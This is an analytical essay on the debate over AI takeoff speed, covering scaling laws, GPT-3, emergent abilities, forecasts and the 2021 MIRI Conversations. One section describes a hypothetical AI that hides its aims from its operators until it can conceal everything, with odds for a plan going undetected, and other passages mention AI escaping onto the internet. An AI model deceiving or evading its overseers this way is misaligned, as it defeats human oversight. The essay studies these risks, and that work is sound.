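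The test has therefore produced no result. Some participants in the dispute argue that takeoff in Christiano's sense has not started, so the fairly smooth improvement of AI so far is little evidence of whether it will be slow. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about what would happen with systems much stronger than any that existed in 2018. Others reply that takeoff has begun, because AI already speeds up programming and mathematics, but that its abilities are more uneven than either side expected. If they are right, Christiano's forecast looks weaker, since he expected AI to have visibly transformed the economy before the most powerful systems arrived.

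Short timelines (forecasts that AGI will arrive within a few years) make a fast result more likely for a similar reason. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030 and world output doubles during 2029. Takeoff would then be slow only if output had also doubled between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. Output grew by only about 3% in 2025. If it grows by the same amount in 2026, it would have to grow by 37% in both 2027 and 2028 to double in time. According to a second-hand account, Christiano himself said that takeoff would probably be fast if AGI came within ten years.

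The inference depends on output doubling within a year almost as soon as AGI exists. If AGI appeared in one laboratory in 2030 but chip shortages, legal restrictions or slow adoption delayed the first one-year doubling until 2037, output would have time to double between 2032 and 2036. The test would then classify the takeoff as slow, even if AGI had appeared abruptly.

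## GPT-3 and scaling laws in the dispute, 2020 to 2022

Statistics on world output could not yet show which side was right, so people looked for evidence in AI research. From 2020, much of it came from language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Their training error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The value of −ln p is 0 if the model was certain of the right token and about 2.3 if it gave that token a probability of 10%.

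### A smooth law for training error

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss falls as developers spend more on training. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. When they divided the computing budget well between model size and data, the loss followed

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

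where C is the computing power used in training and C₀ is a constant. They measured both in petaflop/s-days, each of which is about 8.6 × 10^19 operations, and C₀ came to about 3.1 × 10^8.

Using ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power. At one petaflop/s-day, the formula gives a loss of 2.66, which means the model assigns the right token a typical probability of 7%. At a thousand petaflop/s-days, the loss is 1.88 and the typical probability is about 15%. Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle" assumed returns of this kind. As with chess ratings, their importance depends on what a lower loss allows a model to do.

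The trend held while computing power grew by a factor of about a hundred million. The model's shape mattered much less. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent. Once developers had the transformer, the network design used in these experiments, they could get large gains just by making it bigger. This fits neither side of the 2008 debate very well, since Hanson had expected progress to need many specialised parts and Yudkowsky had expected it to come mainly from insights into design.

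Kaplan and colleagues knew that their law would fail at some point, because text is partly unpredictable and the loss can't reach zero. They also found that their formulas for computing power and data contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, though they said this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as descriptions of experiments over a limited range, since the slope can differ in other ranges.

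"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide changes in what models can do, just as smooth growth in the whole economy does not show which technologies are behind it. This warning anticipated much of the later argument.

### What GPT-3 could do

Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law favoured very large models. They recommended that a developer with ten times the computing power make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020.

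*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3 as a network with 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model of its kind. Its design was nearly the same as its predecessor GPT-2's. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, starting at 125 million parameters. The models' loss stayed close to the earlier trend as computing power increased another hundredfold.

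Earlier language models usually needed further training on thousands of examples before they could do a particular task well. GPT-3 often needed only "few-shot" prompting, in which a user puts perhaps 10 to 100 solved examples before a new problem and the model continues the text, with no change to its parameters. Prompted this way, GPT-3 answered 71.2% of the questions in a trivia test, more than the best specially trained system. It scored 86.4% on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the previous record was 68%. People shown short news articles could tell GPT-3's from human ones only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

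GPT-3's abilities were uneven. It did no better than chance when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it fell well short of specially trained systems on a harder set of factual questions.

Some of these scores, such as those on the trivia test, rose steadily with model size, but arithmetic showed a different pattern. The version with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit additions and subtractions about half the time and scored below 10% on everything harder. The full model, with 175 billion, got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions and about 25% of four-digit ones. It probably had not memorised the answers, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test. But OpenAI trained no model between these two sizes, which differ more than thirteenfold, so the results cannot show whether arithmetic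 ability rose steadily or jumped somewhere in between.

### Two readings of the same model

In July 2020 a user showed GPT-3 writing a working app from a short description, although OpenAI had not trained it for this purpose. Yudkowsky called the case and the trend behind it a "substantial victory" for his model over Hanson's, and asked whether Hanson disputed that the evidence pointed in that direction. The essayist Gwern Branwen also thought the result was momentous. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he wrote that most people, himself included, had been surprised that such an increase in size did not run into diminishing returns. The power law for loss does imply diminishing returns, but people were surprised that the trend had continued and that useful abilities kept appearing.

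The app GPT-3 wrote is better evidence against Hanson than its fluent text. Hanson had argued in a March 2017 blog post that much of what people say and write relies on simple correlations between words, so machines could imitate it without understanding very much. On that view, a convincing news article need not show much understanding. But a program has to work when someone runs it, and GPT-3 had learned to write one without any module built for that purpose.

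Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content held up better. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 210 billion words. A person reading 300 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 2,000 years to read them. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson's incidental predictions in the debate were probably a little better overall than Yudkowsky's.

In a September 2021 chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. He had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalise, and by how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. This meant that AI could make fast gains without the recursive self-improvement he had once thought necessary. He therefore also found it more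 plausible that AI might stay at an interesting level below superintelligence for a while before any foom.

That last concession brings him closer to Christiano, who saw GPT-3 as evidence for the opposite side. In November 2021 Christiano wrote that GPT-3 felt "much (much) closer" to what he had expected than to what Yudkowsky had, since it was far weaker than a human, useful for many things, and produced by extending a trend. MIRI summarises Christiano's view as that GPT-3 was already essentially AGI technology and needed only steady scaling. He thought the interesting claim in the GPT-3 paper was that trends would continue when pessimists had said, on weak grounds, that they would break.

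GPT-3 could count as evidence for Yudkowsky against Hanson on whether a simple design can acquire many abilities, and for Christiano against Yudkowsky on whether weaker versions of such a design come first. Neither point involved I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, because people still did all the work of making GPT-3 larger.

### Does a straight line predict anything people care about?

Matthew Barnett supported Christiano with a graph of results on the Penn Treebank, an old test of language modelling. GPT-3 had cut the best perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 35.8 to 20.5. Barnett judged that ordinary progress would have reached this level in a year or two, so he saw a modest discontinuity at most.

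Gwern answered that perplexity was a precise answer to the wrong question. He asked at what loss a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, and which size of model would first learn tasks from a few examples, questions that nobody could answer. He argued that OpenAI's researchers, even if they had faith in scaling, could not have predicted in 2015 that interesting behaviour would start at around a billion parameters and become impressive at around a hundred billion. In his view, the smooth curve was the average of hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs, each with its own plateau.

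Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern and compared the situation to asking when humans would land on the Moon and being told that brain size had followed a smooth trend for a million years. Alexander gives a similar illustration in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Suppose an AI's effective IQ triples every year, but people can measure it only indirectly. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper about a benchmark, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes everything in society.

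Christiano replied that he was happy to predict how much people would pay for AI or how it would do on any existing benchmark, and that Yudkowsky could propose something else if he thought these measured the wrong thing. Barnett found it a bit suspicious that the quantity said to jump was always hard to measure. He pointed to Google's chatbot research, in which human ratings of how sensible and specific the answers were rose almost linearly as perplexity fell.

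Gwern was right that nobody in the exchange could produce a 2018 forecast of what a model of GPT-3's size would be able to do. But this counts less against gradualism than he suggested, since the gradualists hadn't predicted that such a model would lack GPT-3's abilities. A forecaster needs to know how computing power affects the loss, how the loss affects abilities, and how abilities affect the world. Kaplan and colleagues had measured only the first of these relationships.

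### How smooth error can produce sudden abilities

The second relationship can be abrupt because gains in accuracy at each step compound. If a problem takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the answer, raising accuracy per step from 80% to 95% raises the chance of a correct answer from 11% to 60%. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that each tenfold increase in computing power halves the error rate per step. It also assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never catches one.

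| Computing power | Errors per step | Ten-step problem solved | Fifty-step problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.6% | about 0% |
| 10 | 20% | 11% | about 0% |
| 100 | 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 78% | 28% |

Someone who tested only fifty-step problems would see no improvement from the first two tenfold increases and might conclude that the method didn't work.

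Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases of this kind in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Scores stay near chance up to some model size and then rise well above it. On a broad exam covering 57 subjects, for example, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many operations scored far above chance.

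The response to GPT-3's failure on the test of word meanings is a good example of how people misread a flat curve. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's design might be to blame and proposed trying a different one. Google's PaLM later passed the test with broadly the same design at 540 billion parameters, after a 62-billion-parameter version had failed.

Wei and colleagues considered whether scoring rules created the jumps. On six of the tasks, the loss was improving even in small models whose scores stayed flat, so giving no credit for nearly correct answers had hidden real progress. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because abilities also seemed to emerge on multiple-choice tests, where models don't have to produce a long answer that could be slightly wrong.

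Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues extended this explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the right one, the sudden rise became gradual. In a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the abilities labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Neither rule gives partial credit. Under multiple choice, a model gets credit for a question only if it rates the right option above every wrong one.

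Later work has not fully accepted this. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval task in which each level of difficulty requires a minimum number of layers. Changing the scoring rule would not enable a network with too few layers to solve it. GPT-3 has 96 layers and its 13-billion-parameter version has 40, so only the larger model could do a calculation that needed 50. The retrieval result shows that real thresholds can exist, but not how many of the abilities in Wei's list depend on one. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), still leaves open whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks sudden under a pass-or-fail score and gradual under a finer one.

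Which score matters for the takeoff dispute depends on how people use the system. If an engineer checks every step, the AI's usefulness follows its accuracy per step and rises gradually, as Christiano expected. If the AI works alone on a long task that fails at the first mistake, such as breaking out of a secure network, its usefulness follows the last column of the table. Schaeffer's result is somewhat reassuring even in that case, because researchers who measured accuracy on the individual steps could see the rise coming, although they would have to know which steps to measure.

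Thresholds also move when someone finds a better technique. GPT-3 made headway on adding four- and five-digit numbers only at its full 175 billion parameters. In another experiment that Wei and colleagues report, training models to write out their intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition at only 40 million parameters. A model can therefore gain an ability abruptly, without extra computing power, when its developers learn how to use it. This seems to me the more worrying source of jumps, because scaling laws don't predict it.

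### Forecasts of benchmarks

In August 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt published forecasts he had commissioned from professional forecasters, who predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for June 2022. The forecasters underestimated progress in language models. On MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, the best score in 2021 was about 7%. They expected it to reach 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%, close to their prediction for 2025. On a 57-subject exam, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%.

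The other two results were closer to the forecasts. A video recognition score was 75.3%, slightly above the predicted 73.0%. Progress was slower than expected on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberate manipulation, with a score of 66.6% rather than the predicted 70.4%.

These results count against the idea that anyone can predict future scores from a trend, at least for tests with long chains of reasoning. They are weaker evidence about takeoff. The leap on MATH came from a large model that Google had trained further on mathematical text. The model wrote out its steps, and its final answer was the most common one among many attempts. Each of these ingredients already existed, so a gradualist could call the result a quick accumulation of small improvements. But the forecasters also knew about most of them and still predicted the result would come three years later than it did.

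### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy tried to forecast powerful AI from computing power without using benchmarks. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, using biological quantities as "anchors". If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in its first 30 years. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history might have performed around 10^41. She gave most weight to estimates between these extremes, based on training a network about as large as a brain. She combined the estimates with trends in hardware prices, algorithms and spending to get a median date of around 2050 for such an AI.

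Yudkowsky attacked the method in a fictional dialogue dated October 2021. He argued that the computation an AI needs depends on its algorithm, which nobody knew. He also argued that brains and computers use their operations so differently that the number a brain performs is little guide to the number an AI would need. His example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had correctly forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would match Moravec's own estimate of the brain's computing power by around 2010. Yudkowsky thought this success had no known connection to when AGI would arrive.

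Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, replied that December. According to MIRI's summary, he thought that Moravec's predictions looked good in hindsight, and that Cotra's report gave a soft upper bound on the date, not a point estimate, and did not assume that AGI would come from current deep learning methods.

It is reasonable to use the anchors to set an upper bound on the date. If a known but inefficient method would work with 10^36 operations, a better algorithm can only bring the date forward. The bound is less useful for predicting takeoff, because it doesn't indicate what AI will be able to do with a tenth or a hundredth of that computation. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly a third of the figure for a human's first 30 years. No one could have predicted from the anchors that it would be able to write a passable news article but not reliably add four-digit numbers.

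### The record from 2023 to 2026

Combined measures of AI progress have risen fairly steadily since then, though not at a constant pace. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research organisation Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. Epoch found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model a score of 167 in September 2026, close to the newer trend.

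Scores on single tests have risen much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and humans can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI model scored 0.5% around the test's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. At 15 points a year, the combined index would have risen by only seven or eight points in those six months.

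Part of this contrast arises because designers choose problems that current models fail, so a new test starts near zero and is likely to show a steep rise once models reach the required level. The set-up also matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and on the same day it scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

The acceleration in 2024 is harder to attribute to the choice of test. Extending the earlier rate of about 8 points a year from GPT-4's score would have predicted roughly 154 for September 2026, which is 13 points too low. At the old rate, 13 points equal one to two years of progress, far less than the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts looked for. Gradualists can fairly cite the index as support, but they could not have used its earlier trend to predict the acceleration or which tests AI systems would soon master.

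## The 2021 conversations: weaker systems, thresholds and economic impact

Christiano and Yudkowsky interpreted the same smooth curves in opposite ways, and in September 2021 they argued about it directly. Their exchange was part of a series of written debates between MIRI staff and other researchers, held mostly from September to November. Rob Bensinger edited the logs and began posting them that November as *2021 MIRI Conversations*. The last one, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), appeared on 2 March 2022. MIRI describes the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". They are hard to follow in places because the speakers often talk past each other and break off for the night.

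MIRI had never written a full answer to Christiano's 2018 essay. On 14 September, at Richard Ngo's request, Yudkowsky answered it section by section in the chat. Christiano joined him that evening. A week later Carl Shulman, who had contributed to the 2008 debate, took up the economic questions, and a larger group discussed technological forecasting until 2 October.

### Most of the technology, little of the effect

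Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come before AGI, but he rejected Christiano's inference that this AI would change the world almost as much. In the transcript of their discussion, Yudkowsky thought a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect.

He gave several examples. Fermi's nuclear pile was almost critical an hour before it became critical, but earlier piles had not produced nearly as much power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none was a version of it that flew 80% slower. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas had handled a tenth as many transactions. DeepMind built an earlier AlphaFold, but only AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures well enough to start replacing other methods.

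Christiano answered that crude first versions are normally worth little, which is also why few people work on them. The Wright Flyer needed great improvement before it mattered, and by then aviation had become an industry. He said he would be surprised if $X of research produced something worth far more than $X, although even $10X would not surprise him in a case picked for its success.

Yudkowsky's examples fit this answer fairly well, because the inventions began working suddenly but their effects grew as people improved and adopted them. Fermi's pile produced about half a watt on its first day. The Flyer's longest flight in 1903 lasted less than a minute. Bitcoin started in January 2009, and in May 2010 a programmer paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. Yudkowsky said that AlphaFold 2 had not yet had much effect on the world.

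Ajeya Cotra made this point in a discussion that Christiano and colleagues held from 22 to 24 September. She said that, in Christiano's view, AI's equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight had already happened, for example with AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, and the world was now in the long period of improvement that followed. Christiano's forecast of smooth progress applied to the cost of travelling a mile, not to the height an aircraft could reach when almost nobody was trying to fly.

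Yudkowsky thought this made history fit a story. In his view, the Wright Flyer was the first such machine to fly, and people at the time could not have predicted its success by studying the travel industry. He expected AGI to be the same kind of event.

The comparison with aircraft leaves out a difference that favours Yudkowsky. People needed decades to turn the Flyer into an airliner because they had to do all the redesigning. An AGI might do much of its own redesigning, so a poor prototype could become powerful without an industry forming around it. Whether a crude AGI would have a small effect therefore depends on how quickly it could improve itself.

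### Abilities that matter only above a threshold

Yudkowsky also argued that smooth progress in an AI's abilities can produce an abrupt change in its behaviour. In his example, an AI with aims its operators would oppose does nothing while it can conceal only 95% of what its actions mean, because it expects to be caught, and acts once it is very confident of concealing everything. Its skill at concealment may have improved gradually, perhaps over only two hours, but its operators would see none of the small, failed rebellions that Barnett had expected.

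Such a threshold can be sharp. If a plan takes 100 steps and the AI has a 95% chance of hiding each one, it has a 0.6% chance of completing the plan unnoticed. At 99.9% per step, that chance is 90%. This improvement requires a fifty-fold cut in the error rate, which would take between five and six years if errors halved every year. Researchers who tested concealment directly would therefore have plenty of time to notice the improvement.

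Yudkowsky thought operators might hold back for similar reasons. A company whose AI could design tiny factories, but not ones good enough to protect the world from other AIs, would attract unwelcome attention by showing them off, so it might keep quiet until the AI improved. A weaker system that showed early signs of concealment might even reassure its developers, since they would see it avoiding things they regard as bad.

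Christiano's general answer to arguments about thresholds was that earlier systems could have done practically the same things as a world-ending prototype. He argued that if a system can "foom" in a day, some system years earlier could have done it in a month, and so would have done it first. If the time required halves each year, for example, the one-month system appears about five years before the one-day system.

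This answer addresses abilities well but doesn't adequately address concealment. A system that could take over slowly would still have to escape notice for a month, and it might do better to wait. However, Christiano's argument also implies that many other AIs would be in use by then, and developers could use some of them to watch for concealment. Yudkowsky's scenario is most convincing if a single project improves its system quickly and outsiders cannot examine it.

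### When AI overtakes human researchers

The two men's main disagreement about self-improvement concerned the moment when AI becomes more important than people to AI research. Christiano expected the value of AI's contribution to rise gradually until people and AI together made progress twice as fast as people alone. The next doubling of the research pace might take six months, and the one after that three. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the one before, they take 12 months in total (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …). Christiano was therefore describing an intelligence explosion within about a year, after a period in which AI had visibly sped up research.

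He asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds. He thought it should do so once it was about as fast as they were, just as human culture had overtaken biological evolution when it became about as fast as evolution. Yudkowsky instead emphasized that humans had gone from being mediocre at improving their mental methods to being barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, which is an instant by evolution's standards. By analogy, he thought a system that was mediocre at self-improvement would precede a great one by about a month, or possibly an hour.

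Yudkowsky again used the example of the nuclear pile to support this. In another conversation, Christiano asked why an AI civilisation, even one working entirely alone, would make almost no progress and then suddenly progress very quickly.

The reactor model partly supports Christiano, as a calculation that neither man made in this exchange shows. Suppose people supply one unit of improvement, and each unit enables AI to add k more. The total is

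1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

| k | Total improvement per unit of human work |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

If k rises by 0.1 a year, AI doubles the pace of research five years before k reaches 1 and multiplies it by ten one year before. Fermi's team relied on the same effect when they watched the neutron count climb as they added layers to the pile. Crossing k = 1 would therefore be a surprise only if k jumped, perhaps from 0.2 to 1.2, because somebody had found a much better design, or if AI's work were useless to human researchers until the AI could do everything alone.

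Christiano thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to the AI's abilities, and then one day became willing. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's forecast would fail if journal editors remained slow while everything else became faster. Christiano replied that he meant the output of the whole system, including all its real bottlenecks.

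They made less progress on how to measure that output. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a fixed task requires, or how good the results from fixed resources are. Yudkowsky thought these measures would be interesting but doubted that they captured anything important. He said he had only a rough feeling that AI had progressed faster from 2015 to 2017 than from 2018 to 2020.

### Competition and secrets

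Christiano expected competition to prevent one project from finding a huge improvement that everyone else had missed, because he believed that valuable technology usually takes a lot of work and that larger rewards attract more people to do it. He thought an individual AI project might suddenly start working after its developers learned a new training trick, but the best available system would advance more steadily because the leading projects would already have found the easy improvements.

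Christiano estimated that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research and perhaps $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected this to grow to trillions. Unlike AlphaGo, a future project would then be competing with an industry. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if investment went from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky thought this assumed a world without secrets, the investor Peter Thiel's term for important facts that people could discover but few know. For Christiano to be right, many powerful actors would have to know which path led to AGI, understand how profitable it was, and already be investing in it. Yudkowsky thought governments' failure to build vaccine factories before Covid-19 showed how often people leave valuable opportunities unused. A field can also contain billions of dollars of research and still neglect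 one direction. Before AlphaGo, many companies were investing in better software, but no other medium-sized team with a large company's chips was building a system like it.

That objection is sound, because total spending says little about how widely researchers search. A thousand laboratories may all refine one design and never try a similar one. But the objection shows only that a secret could exist. The leading systems since 2021 have mostly been larger, refined descendants of GPT-3, built by several companies, which is closer to what Christiano described. In his follow-up comments, Yudkowsky allowed that AGI might come from continuing a well-known and profitable approach that many firms were racing to develop. He thought it would probably kill everyone anyway.

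### Regulation and the forecast of normal growth

Yudkowsky expected economic growth to continue at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone almost at once, with no period of 30% or 3,000% growth first. He was happy to predict that no four-year doubling of output would come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as a one-year doubling.

One of his reasons was that world output tends to return to its trend after a disturbance. An AGI building its own advanced technology could leave that trend because nothing would pull it back. His other reason was regulation. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would help very little, since the delay comes from testing and approval. An AI able to build houses would face the same laws that prevent people from building them. He believed that small amounts of cleverness achieved little in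 the economy, and that only inventions able to get around the rules succeeded. E-gold, an earlier digital currency, had run into legal trouble, while Bitcoin escaped regulators long enough to become enormous.

Christiano thought it improbable that every country would refuse to build factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. Shulman went through the American economy in more detail. Manufacturing was worth trillions of dollars, and the law allowed robotic factories. Restaurants, groceries and hotels were worth around a trillion, and finance more than that. Software was worth nearly half a trillion, and hardly anyone regulated how companies wrote it. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could relay a machine's advice.

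Yudkowsky replied that this way of thinking seemed to leave out disasters. He said that if he had applied it in early 2020, he would have expected some country to let companies build vaccine factories well before approval and sell the doses abroad. Shulman answered that pharmaceuticals were in the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy, and that past growth figures already included a normal amount of stupidity. He said AI would still have a very large effect even if stupidity reduced it to a similar degree.

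Shulman has the stronger argument in this exchange, because regulation would make a four-year doubling harder but wouldn't make normal growth the obvious forecast. If regulation froze half of the economy, the other half would have to triple for total output to double, which takes growth of about 32% a year for four years. If it froze 80%, the remaining fifth would have to grow sixfold, or about 57% a year. Those rates are extreme, but both men were discussing an extreme technology. However, prices fall in the sectors that grow, as in the earlier example of software and housing, so measured output would rise less than in these calculations.

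Yudkowsky's argument about timing is stronger. He thought people in AI might realise that things had become strange less than four years before the end. That would be too little time for a four-year doubling, however permissive the law was. Christiano agreed that if this happened in 2025, some important assumptions behind his forecast would have failed. Shulman expected broadly human-level AI to lead to an intelligence explosion in less than a year. But he thought weaker AI would produce a great deal of economic value before then, because it would make up for its limits with enormous experience.

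Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from the pandemic, but said that if AI clearly caused such growth, events would look much more like Christiano's view. Growth of a little over 3% in 2024 and 2025 fits both forecasts, since Christiano never said when the acceleration would begin. Continued normal growth can only gradually support Yudkowsky's forecast, and if the catastrophe he also predicted happened, no one would be able to assess the forecast afterwards.

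Christiano said that his main change of mind from the first conversation was about economic impact. He had expected Yudkowsky to predict sudden, very profitable products, but learned that Yudkowsky expected bureaucracy to prevent them, even if someone could suddenly build a world-ending system. The two therefore could not easily use revenue to test their disagreement.

### What bridges and steamships can show

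Bensinger doubted that the history of other technologies could help much. He argued that it is a fact about computer science whether some algorithm, different from current ones, can do science as well as people without huge amounts of computing power. In his view, a world with such an algorithm need not have had more sudden jumps in bridge lengths or ship sizes than a world without one.

In a forecasting discussion with Christiano and others, Bensinger imagined an alien telling someone in 1800 that new physics would one day make possible a bomb that could destroy a city. The listener might ask whether it could also destroy the whole Earth. Bensinger thought that even a little uncertain physics would help answer that question more than any number of facts about telescopes and steam engines. For AGI, he thought the relevant facts were about human intelligence, which had already taken over the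 world once.

Rohin Shah replied that people can use history as a starting point when they know few details. If one technology in twenty had made a comparable jump, he would start at about 5% and then adjust. He compared this to hearing that a stranger called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her house. This seems unlikely at first because most people don't have one, but much more likely after learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. "Totally new physics" justifies a similar adjustment for a bomb. Shah saw nothing equivalent for AI, since he thought AGI might simply be a scaled-up version of existing AI.

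The 5% was not a measurement, and a reader commenting on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* had compiled a list of technologies and found a much higher rate of large discontinuities, about 24%. Shah answered that AI research was already sixty years old, so people had probably found many of the easy breakthroughs. He added that predicting a jump near human level is more specific than predicting one at some point in a technology's history.

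Holden Karnofsky asked how one could give Bensinger's kind of argument more than a 5% probability without doing the same for countless start-ups, many of which also have a plausible story and depend on unknown facts about physics. Thiel had invested in several such companies, and Karnofsky didn't think any had come close to its most ambitious goals. The comparison is a useful check on arguments that seem plausible to the people making them, although no start-up's product had a precedent as impressive as human intelligence.

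Ngo suggested that even if bridges and minds have nothing in common, history might still show that great leaps of insight are rare, or that people tend to exaggerate the importance of new technology. Bensinger answered that nobody in 1800 could have worked out from either fact how powerful a nuclear bomb would be.

He was right about that, but how powerful an invention is and how people arrive at it are separate questions. Physics determines a bomb's yield. Whether one team finds the design long before anyone else also depends on how researchers work, and the history of other fields is evidence about that. Shulman used this history to argue that thousands of people had already explored a vast range of ideas, including much of computer science, and that huge leaps from single discoveries had been very rare. He thought feedback from AI to AI research would produce wild acceleration anyway,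 and that a great algorithmic leap at the same time would be a "separate, additional miracle".

On Yudkowsky's view the leap sets off the explosion, so calling the leap "separate" makes it look less likely than it is. The leap only has to come before gradual progress reaches the same point. If leaps of the necessary size occur about once in fifty years, the chance of at least one is 33% if gradual progress would take twenty years and 10% if it would take five. On these assumptions, short timelines make a sudden breakthrough less likely. Shah had a similar intuition, and particularly doubted that there would be an equivalent to new physics if AGI was near.

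### Steve Jobs's missing successor

Yudkowsky tested gradualism against examples of human talent. He had heard a story from Nick Beckstead, a researcher and grant-maker, that Steve Jobs had looked for someone with 90% of his talent to take over Apple and failed, although the company could have paid almost anything. Yudkowsky had also spent years writing essays that he hoped would produce more people like him, and thought this had largely failed. Humans are far more numerous than AGI projects will be, and much more alike, so if the most capable people have no close rivals, he saw little reason to expect the leading AI project to have any.

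Christiano saw no connection between his expectation that future technology would resemble past technology and the question of how much people differ. Ngo asked for evidence that Jobs had looked hard for anyone other than Tim Cook, and noted that Apple's share price looked very healthy. Karnofsky thought that people who enter a field early often stay ahead of more talented latecomers because they have more experience and context.

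Shulman gave the most convincing explanation. If a role requires several rare qualities at once, suitable people become extremely scarce even when each quality varies smoothly. For example, if someone must be in the top 1% on each of four unrelated traits, only one person in 100 million qualifies, or about 80 people worldwide. Large markets then magnify small differences, since a slightly better manager is worth far more to a huge company. Shulman inferred from data on innovation, income and market share that leading technology projects would be months to a few years ahead and that a few firms, often with one clear leader, would dominate.

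Yudkowsky suspected that gradualists could explain any case after the fact and still expect AI progress to be smooth. The complaint is fair to the extent that nobody had predicted the shortage of successors. But the example is better evidence about the gap between competitors than about the speed of progress. Apple could not give Jobs's judgement to someone else, while AI laboratories can copy a published design or hire the people who built it.

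### Smoothness and missing insights

Part of the dispute was about words. Christiano suggested that progress might always be somewhat lumpy, and that he called this "pretty smooth" while Yudkowsky called it "pretty lumpy". Christiano was also mostly talking about measures people try to improve, such as performance and usefulness, while Yudkowsky was thinking of whether an AI would act against its operators or could redesign itself. AI Impacts' survey could show how often tracked measures jump, but not whether a smooth rise in ability might produce a sudden change in behaviour.

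Christiano and Yudkowsky even used the word "foom" differently. Christiano said GPT-3 would foom with very little additional engineering, but much more slowly than humans had. He cared about when AI would outrun human civilisation, and he saw no special point at which self-improvement began. Yudkowsky, who thought GPT-3 was not on a smooth path to AGI, couldn't tell which side of that question each of them should be on.

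Ngo's doubts were about Yudkowsky's basic concepts. One was "consequentialism", by which Yudkowsky meant searching through possible courses of events and choosing the ones that score highest. Ngo was sceptical, according to MIRI's summary, that this concept was very useful for predicting what powerful AI would do. According to Issa Rice's wiki, Yudkowsky defended both consequentialism and recursive self-improvement as useful abstractions about the real world, while Ngo thought they were wrong, or at least messier to apply than Yudkowsky believed.

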